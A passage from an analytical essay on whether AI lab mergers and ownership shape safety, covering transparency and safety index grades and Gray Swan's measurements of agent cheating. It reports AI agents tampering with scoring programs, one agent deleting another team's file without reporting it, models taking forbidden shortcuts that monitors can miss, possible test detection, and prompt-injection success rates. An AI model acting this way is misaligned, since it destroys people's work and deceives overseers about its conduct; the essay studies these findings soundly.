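Transformer warns that these experts may avoid some topics and slowly come to think like their new colleagues. It also acknowledges that academics have bad incentives of their own and that lab employees are surprisingly open in criticising their employers. Six well-known names don't show how many experts have moved, but even a few moves could matter a lot because few people know enough to check a lab's claims.

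Staff movement already affects the people who compare labs. Kevin Klyman, a main author of the transparency index discussed below, started a job at Google in October 2025. The team had finalised the scores by then, and a co-author independently reviewed his contributions. The review was a sensible precaution, but it can't remove the influence of a job that a researcher only hopes to get.

### Non-compete agreements and trade secrets

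According to Fortune, AI companies try to keep researchers with very high pay and strict non-compete agreements. These agreements make retention rates harder to compare, because California doesn't enforce them but English courts can enforce reasonable ones. DeepMind's 78 percent retention rate may therefore partly reflect its London staff's contracts. Separate rates for London and California would help show how much.

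Employers in California can still sue over trade secrets. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had recruited its staff to obtain confidential technology. OpenAI denied this. Counting such lawsuits would be a poor measure of how much knowledge moves between labs, because some companies sue more readily than others and engineers who take knowledge with them in memory rarely leave evidence for a court.

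### Disclosure has declined

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and several other universities, is the broadest measure of openness. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models and how they build them. The average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100. IBM, which is far from the frontier, came first, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last.

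Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several indicators stricter and scored some companies for the first time, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney. If those four had averaged 20, for example, the other nine would have averaged about 49. A fairer comparison would apply the same indicators to the same companies in both years.

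According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Google, OpenAI, Meta and four other companies submitted their own reports, while the Stanford team had to write them for Anthropic, xAI and four others. Participation also matters, because a company that fills in its own report can point to disclosures that outsiders might miss.

The index is of little use for judging the recent mergers. It scored Meta on Llama 4, which came out before Meta founded Superintelligence Labs, and xAI on Grok 3, which came out before SpaceX bought xAI. It scored Google on Gemini 2.5, two years after Google Brain and DeepMind merged. By then OpenAI and others had also become more secretive, so the merger's effect is hard to separate from the wider trend.

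A lab can also be open in one way and secretive in another. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on information sharing, giving credit for disclosing things like safety policies and the instructions a company gives its models. DeepSeek gives away its models but received a D−, while Anthropic keeps its best models closed and received a B+, the highest grade in that category.

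### The AI Safety Index

The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, grades companies twice a year. For the latest edition, published in July 2026, seven experts volunteered to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

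| Company | Overall (score) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
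| Alibaba | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Letter grades can make small differences look large. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 points, and xAI missed a D− by 0.05. The gap between the top three and the other labs is much larger and is unlikely to depend on how the experts weighted the indicators.

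The evidence for this edition ends on June 3, 2026, so the grades don't reflect the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's pauses or the White House accord. The grades also depend partly on the institute's views about what makes a lab safe. The institute called for a pause in 2023, and it now wants Anthropic to restore its promise to pause.

Two organisational changes happened between the December 2025 edition and this one. SpaceX bought xAI, which dropped from a D to an F. Meta's new lab released its first model and a fuller safety framework, and Meta rose from a D to a D+. But DeepSeek also dropped from a D to an F without being bought or merged, so the SpaceX deal is a weak explanation for xAI's decline. The framework probably contributed to Meta's improvement, although Meta might have written one without reorganising.

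The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that voluntary safety rules are eroding before governments have a lasting replacement. The four labs have very different histories, so a shared cause such as competition explains the retreat better than any one merger or split does.

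Some of the Future of Life Institute's criticisms concern how companies are organised. The institute says it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement, and it wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. These findings are more useful for studying mergers than the overall grades are, because a merger can directly change who has the power to stop a release.

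### How often agents cheat

The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It directly measures how models behave, which a lab's policies don't show. One test gives AI agents ordinary tasks and counts how often they cheat, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, and didn't report it.

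| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon are 55 percentage points apart, a wider gap than the one between OpenAI's best model and xAI's Grok. Both come from the same merged lab with the same owner, so ownership can't explain the difference. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic didn't merge or split between the two releases. A model's size and training evidently matter a great deal.

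The rates still differ by company, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models having the seven lowest. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the two companies may share methods or habits that reduce cheating. A commercial explanation is at least as plausible. Both companies earn a lot from coding agents, and their customers notice when an agent deletes the wrong file. Google, by contrast, admitted in 2026 that it had fallen behind in coding agents.

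Small differences in the table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, which almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's rate. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

The labs rank differently on other tests. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five models for forbidden shortcuts in cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, Anthropic's less often than OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The true rates may be higher, because the AI monitor used to detect the shortcuts can miss some.

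Google does best on Gray Swan's test of resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 94.3 percent for an open Nvidia model. Different Gray Swan tests could be used to argue that Google's merger helped safety or that it harmed safety.

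### Why organisational history is hard to isolate

Of the five American labs in the Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI score highest, and they are the only two that don't belong to a larger company. This is weak evidence that independence makes a lab safer. There are ten ways to choose two labs out of five, so these two would take the top places by chance one time in ten. Someone who tested five unrelated characteristics, each with the same one-in-ten chance of matching the top two perfectly, would find at least one match 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41).

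Anthropic and OpenAI were also both founded with a safety mission, have an unusual body that can influence or control the board, and make most of their money from selling AI. Five labs are too few to tell which of these similarities matters, and they aren't all independent cases, because former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

Differences in capability and money also make labs hard to compare. The three labs with the best safety grades usually have the most capable models, and they can afford large testing teams. A merger often changes a lab's finances and ownership on the same day, as when xAI gained access to Starlink's earnings, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Capability can distort cheating rates in either direction, because a stronger model can find more shortcuts but can also solve more tasks without them, and it may detect that it is being tested.

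Regulation can make a lab look more careful than it is. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet, and Altman told staff that the government would approve early customers one by one, according to Transformer. The time between finishing a model and releasing it would otherwise be a good measure of a lab's caution, but the government imposed this delay.

More such rules may come. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would let a new regulator block dangerous models. One of the three would also require approval before every release of an advanced model. If Congress passed any of these bills in the same year as a merger, safety practice could improve at every lab, and researchers might wrongly credit the merger.

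Leaders often change when the organisation does. If xAI's safety work got worse after SpaceX bought the company, the cause could have been the new owner, Jimmy Ba's departure or the choice of his replacement.

### Studies that could separate the causes

A good study would compare the change at a merged lab with the change at other labs over the same months, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, using invented numbers, that xAI's models cheated in 60 percent of runs before the SpaceX deal and 50 percent afterwards, while the rate at other labs fell from 30 to 10 percent. xAI's rate fell by 10 points after the deal, but the rate at other labs fell by 20, so xAI did 10 points worse than expected from the comparison.

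This data could be available fairly soon. Gray Swan could run the current test on models from before and after each deal, though it has published cheating rates for only 20 models so far. Labs would have to keep their old closed models available to testers. The study should also include several models from each lab, because Google's models differ so much from one another.

The method assumes that, without the merger, the merged lab would have changed as the other labs did. Researchers can partly check this by seeing whether the labs changed in similar ways before the deal. A harder problem is that rivals may react to a merger, as the race models predict. If OpenAI sped up in response to SpaceX's money, it would be a bad comparison for xAI. Labs far from the frontier are less likely to react, but they also differ more from xAI in capability and funding.

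Comparing teams inside one company would avoid many of these problems, because the teams have the same owner and face the same laws. Google moved some of its research teams into DeepMind in April 2023 and others a year later. A researcher could count the papers each team published before and after its move, using the teams that hadn't yet moved as the comparison. If each team published less soon after its own move, the merger would be a much more convincing explanation than the industry's general turn towards secrecy. But Google didn't choose the order at random, and it may have started with the teams whose work it most wanted to protect.

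A government could randomize inspections, although nobody is going to randomize mergers. If the White House task force randomly chose which training runs the accord's outside auditors examined closely, it could learn whether close inspection reduces dangerous faults, regardless of the lab's history. The auditors would need to check the remaining runs for the same faults later, or the inspected runs would look worse simply because more of their faults had been found.
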